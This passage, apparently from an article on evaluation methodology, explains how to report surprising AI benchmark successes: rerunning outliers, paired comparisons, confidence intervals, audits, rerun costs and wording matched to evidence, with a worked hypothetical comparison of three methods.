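2. Passes out of runs, for every method on every instance, with the original runs separate from the fresh reruns. Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Do Repetitions Matter?*, mention two mathematics problems that only Grok-4 solved, and describe the step that each one required. Every model had 12 runs at each problem, three in each of four combinations of language and prompt. The account leaves out how many of Grok-4's 12 passed, and one pass would mean something very different from 12.
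3. The conditions. Give the limits on tokens and time, the tools, any feedback or human help, and the rule for stopping. Li and colleagues, for example, gave each agent 45 minutes to work and its finished program another five minutes to run, with no internet access. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, also asks for the exact prompts and the versions of the model, problems, scaffold and grader. If the provider offers no fixed version of the model, the dates of the runs have to serve instead.
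4. An interval for each method's score on the subset, and a statement of whether it covers only these instances or others like them.
5. The paired comparison. For each rival, give the number of instances on which each method did better, and the p-value or interval for the difference. Say how many such comparisons there were.
6. The audit. Say who read the surprising passes, what they checked and how many passes they rejected. Include the rivals' failures, since a faulty grader may have caused them.
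7. The trajectories. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, found that 83 percent of 24 systems came with their code but only 38 percent with random seeds or execution logs. Code alone can't settle what happened in a particular run, because a new run may turn out differently. If the problems are secret, the researchers can show the logs to an independent auditor instead of publishing them.

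*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a similar minimum standard for agents in general. It also recommends reporting separately how many tasks an agent attempted, completed, completed within the rules, and completed with outside confirmation. For a single surprising success, the last count matters most.

### A claim and its correction

A hypothetical paper compares a new method, A, with two existing ones, B and C. The benchmark has eight problems that take human experts more than four hours, and the authors chose these as the hard subset before running anything. In one run per problem, A solved four, B two and C one. The abstract reads, "A solves half of the hardest problems, twice as many as the best existing method, including one that existing methods cannot solve."

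The authors then run each method ten more times on each problem, a number they fix in advance, with the same tools and token limit. They read all of A's passing runs on problem 5 and find no faults.

| Problem | Passed in the original run | A, fresh reruns | B, fresh reruns | C, fresh reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, C | 9/10 | 8/10 | 7/10 |
| 2 | A, B | 7/10 | 8/10 | 4/10 |
| 3 | A, B | 6/10 | 3/10 | 2/10 |
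| 4 | none | 4/10 | 5/10 | 1/10 |
| 5 | A only | 3/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| 6 | none | 1/10 | 2/10 | 0/10 |
| 7 | none | 1/10 | 1/10 | 0/10 |
| 8 | none | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| Total | A 4, B 2, C 1 | 31/80 | 27/80 | 14/80 |

The original result, "half of the hardest problems," was a little lucky. In the fresh reruns, A passed 31 of 80, or 39 percent. A 95 percent confidence interval for problems of this kind has to treat the eight problems as the sample, not the 80 runs. A's eight pass rates have a standard deviation of 0.323, so the standard error is 0.323/√8 = 0.114. With only eight problems, the multiplier is 2.36 instead of the usual 1.96, which gives an interval of 39 percent plus or minus 27 points, or about 12 to 66 percent.

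For these eight problems alone, only run noise matters. The sum of rate × (1 − rate) over A's eight results is 1.17. Dividing this by the number of reruns per problem minus one, taking the square root and dividing by the number of problems gives a standard error of √(1.17/9)/8 = 0.045, and so an interval of 30 to 48 percent. Readers need to know which interval they are looking at. NIST, the US standards agency, warns in its *New Report* that common ways of analysing benchmarks may mix up different notions of performance.

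The reruns don't support the claim that A solves "twice as many as the best existing method." B passed 27 of 80 runs, or 34 percent. A did better than B on problems 1, 3 and 5 and worse on problems 2, 4 and 6, so the sign test gives a p-value of 1. A's average lead is 5 points, and the eight differences have a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval is 5 ± 2.36 × 16.9/√8, or −9 to 19 points. Part of the original gap was bad luck for B, which failed problem 1 at first and then solved it in eight of ten reruns.

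The evidence for a difference between A and C is stronger. A did better on seven problems and tied on the eighth, which gives a p-value of 2/2⁷ = 0.016. Doubling it to allow for two comparisons gives 0.03.

The claim that existing methods "cannot solve" problem 5 is also too strong. Three passes in ten against none in ten give a one-sided p-value of 0.105 for each rival. Ten failures only rule out success rates above about 26 percent, so B or C might still solve the problem one time in five. It is also unsurprising that A alone solved some problem. If the rates in the table are the true ones, the chance that only A passes problem 3 in a single run of each method is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.34. Summing such probabilities over all eight problems gives the average number that only one method would solve each time the original comparison was repeated: 1.1 for A and 0.8 for B.

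The paper could therefore say: "On eight problems that take experts more than four hours, A passed 31 of 80 runs, B 27 and C 14. A did better than C (p = 0.03, corrected for two comparisons), but we found no clear difference between A and B. A solved problem 5 in three of ten reruns, while B and C each failed all ten. Ten reruns per model are too few to show that A is better at this problem."

### Matching the wording to the evidence

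| Wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| "Solved once in m runs" | One pass that survives an audit, with m counting every run |
| "Solves this instance in some runs" | Several passes among the fresh reruns, such as 3 of 10 |
| "Solves this instance in most runs" | An interval entirely above 50 percent, such as the 60 to 98 percent from 9 passes in 10 fresh reruns |
| "Solves this instance more than 90 percent of the time" | 29 passes in 29 planned reruns |
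| "Solves this instance more often than the compared methods" | Fresh reruns of every method, with a significant difference from each rival |
| "Solves problems of this kind more often than the compared methods" | Instances that nobody chose using these results, with a significant paired difference from each rival |

In the made-up example, A passes problem 1 in nine of ten runs, which counts as solving it "in most runs". B passes in eight and just misses that label because its interval starts at 49 percent. Reports should always give the counts with the labels, because the labels alone would suggest a real difference between two methods that are practically tied on this problem.

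The broadest wording in the table can apply to an unreliable method. Method A fails most of its runs, but it still seems to be better than C at problems of this kind, if the eight problems are typical.

The table omits "cannot solve" because no number of failures supports that claim. After ten failures in ten fresh reruns, authors can write that a method "failed all ten runs, so its success rate is probably below 26 percent".

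### What the reruns cost

One objection is that few groups can afford all this. Jarmak notes that three runs cost roughly three times as much as one. Bjarnason and colleagues, who work at a university, accept that cost is a valid concern for groups with little computing power, but argue that decisions based on bad data cost more in the long run.

Most of the expense disappears if researchers rerun only the problems they want to make claims about. The 60,000 runs by Bjarnason and colleagues used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run. At that rate, comparing five methods on a benchmark of 500 problems would cost:

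| Plan | Runs | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original comparison, one run per method and problem | 2,500 | 1.07 billion |
| Ten reruns of every method on 1 outlier | 50 | 21 million |
| Ten reruns of every method on 10 outliers | 500 | 213 million |
| Ten reruns of every method on 50 outliers | 2,500 | 1.07 billion |
| Ten reruns of every method on the whole benchmark | 25,000 | 10.7 billion |

Checking one headline problem adds 2 percent to the compute used for the original comparison, and checking ten adds 20 percent, while repeating the whole benchmark adds 1,000 percent. Rerunning only the outliers saves less compute when there are more of them. Researchers who want to claim that their method has more outliers than rival methods must also rerun the rivals' outliers, and on 500 problems the total could easily reach 50. These reruns also support claims only about the problems rerun, not a new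 score for the benchmark.

These figures come from three open-weight models on ordinary software bugs, and runs on hard problems are often much longer. On The Last Ones, the AI Security Institute's cyber range, each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens. Ten attempts by each of three models could take 3 billion, nearly three times as many tokens as the entire single-run comparison above. The objection is serious for tasks that use this many tokens, and evaluators may have to run fewer attempts and record how many steps each one completed.

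Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues suggest two runs as a default for small teams. They ran eight models three times on 105 mathematics problems. In 10 of 12 cases, ranking the models by one run reversed the order of at least one pair compared with ranking them by all three. Two runs removed about 83 percent of these reversals. That figure is probably optimistic, because the two runs were compared with a three-run ranking that included them. The advice also applies to rankings over many problems. On a single problem, passing both runs is compatible with a success rate as low as 16 percent.

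### What one run per problem can support

A group that can run each problem only once can still make a broad claim if it has enough problems, because the sign test already allows for random variation between runs. If a new method solves 60 problems on a large benchmark that its rival fails, and the rival solves 35 that the new method fails, the p-value is about 0.014. The group can then report that the new method solves problems of this kind more often than its rival, but it can't say which of the 60 the new method would solve again.

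This works for comparing two finished systems. A claim that one training method is better needs several trained models, because training is partly random too. Jarmak cites a 2018 experiment by Reimers and Gurevych that compared single scores from two identical systems. Up to 26 percent of the comparisons showed a "significant" difference at the 0.05 level.

One run on a small benchmark supports much less. In *ORAgentBench*, GPT-5.4 passed 38 of the 107 tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 37, in one run each. Li and colleagues call GPT-5.4 the best agent, but a lead of one task is no evidence that it would come first again in another run. They are more careful in another experiment, where they gave GPT-5.4 different sets of written guidance. They did only one full run with each set, so they describe the differences in results but don't claim to have measured the guidance's effect.

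The same modest wording suits a single hard problem. The group can report that its method solved the problem in one run, that somebody checked the solution, and that each of the four other methods failed in one run. This supports the claim that the method can solve the problem. If the abstract will mention the problem, the 50 reruns in the table are probably the best use of any leftover money.

### Reporting an outlier as a lead

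Waiting for statistical significance can hide the first signs of a new ability. Claude Mythos Preview's lead over the next best model on The Last Ones was not statistically significant, but GPT-5.5 soon completed the range too. A rule against publishing results with p-values above 0.05 would have held back an early sign of real progress.

A significance threshold should limit what researchers claim, but they can still report an outlier at once if they call it a lead and add what readers need to judge it: the number of problems and methods they looked at, the result of the audit, the other possible explanations, and the test that would settle the matter. Before the reruns, the made-up paper could have reported the result this way: "In one run of each method on eight problems, only A solved problem 5. We checked the solution and found no fault. With three methods and eight problems, a result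 like this often occurs by chance, so we will run each method 20 more times on this problem."

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* shows how to follow up on a promising result. GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of the 48 problems, including four that no model had solved before. Epoch AI disclosed that it had entered the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website after its own software ran into timeouts, and it asked several problem authors to review the solutions. One of them, the topologist Joel Hass, proposed a harder version of his problem, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved that too. Solving a new version is better evidence of a general ability than solving the original again. Another author, Jay Pantone, said the solutions to his two problems were valid but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended, so they support a narrower conclusion about the model. The result was worth following up, since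 later models have solved nearly all of Tier 4.

Other leads disappear when the runs are repeated. Jarmak compared two configurations of a coding agent on five tasks, and one came out 0.054 ahead on average. It had scored 0.300 higher on one task, which added 0.060 to its average, more than the whole lead. She then ran both configurations three more times on all five tasks, 30 runs in total. On the task that had stood out, both scored 0.800 every time. The original gap on that task had come from one unusually bad run by the lower-scoring configuration. Across all five tasks, the average lead shrank to 0.0035, with an interval that included zero.
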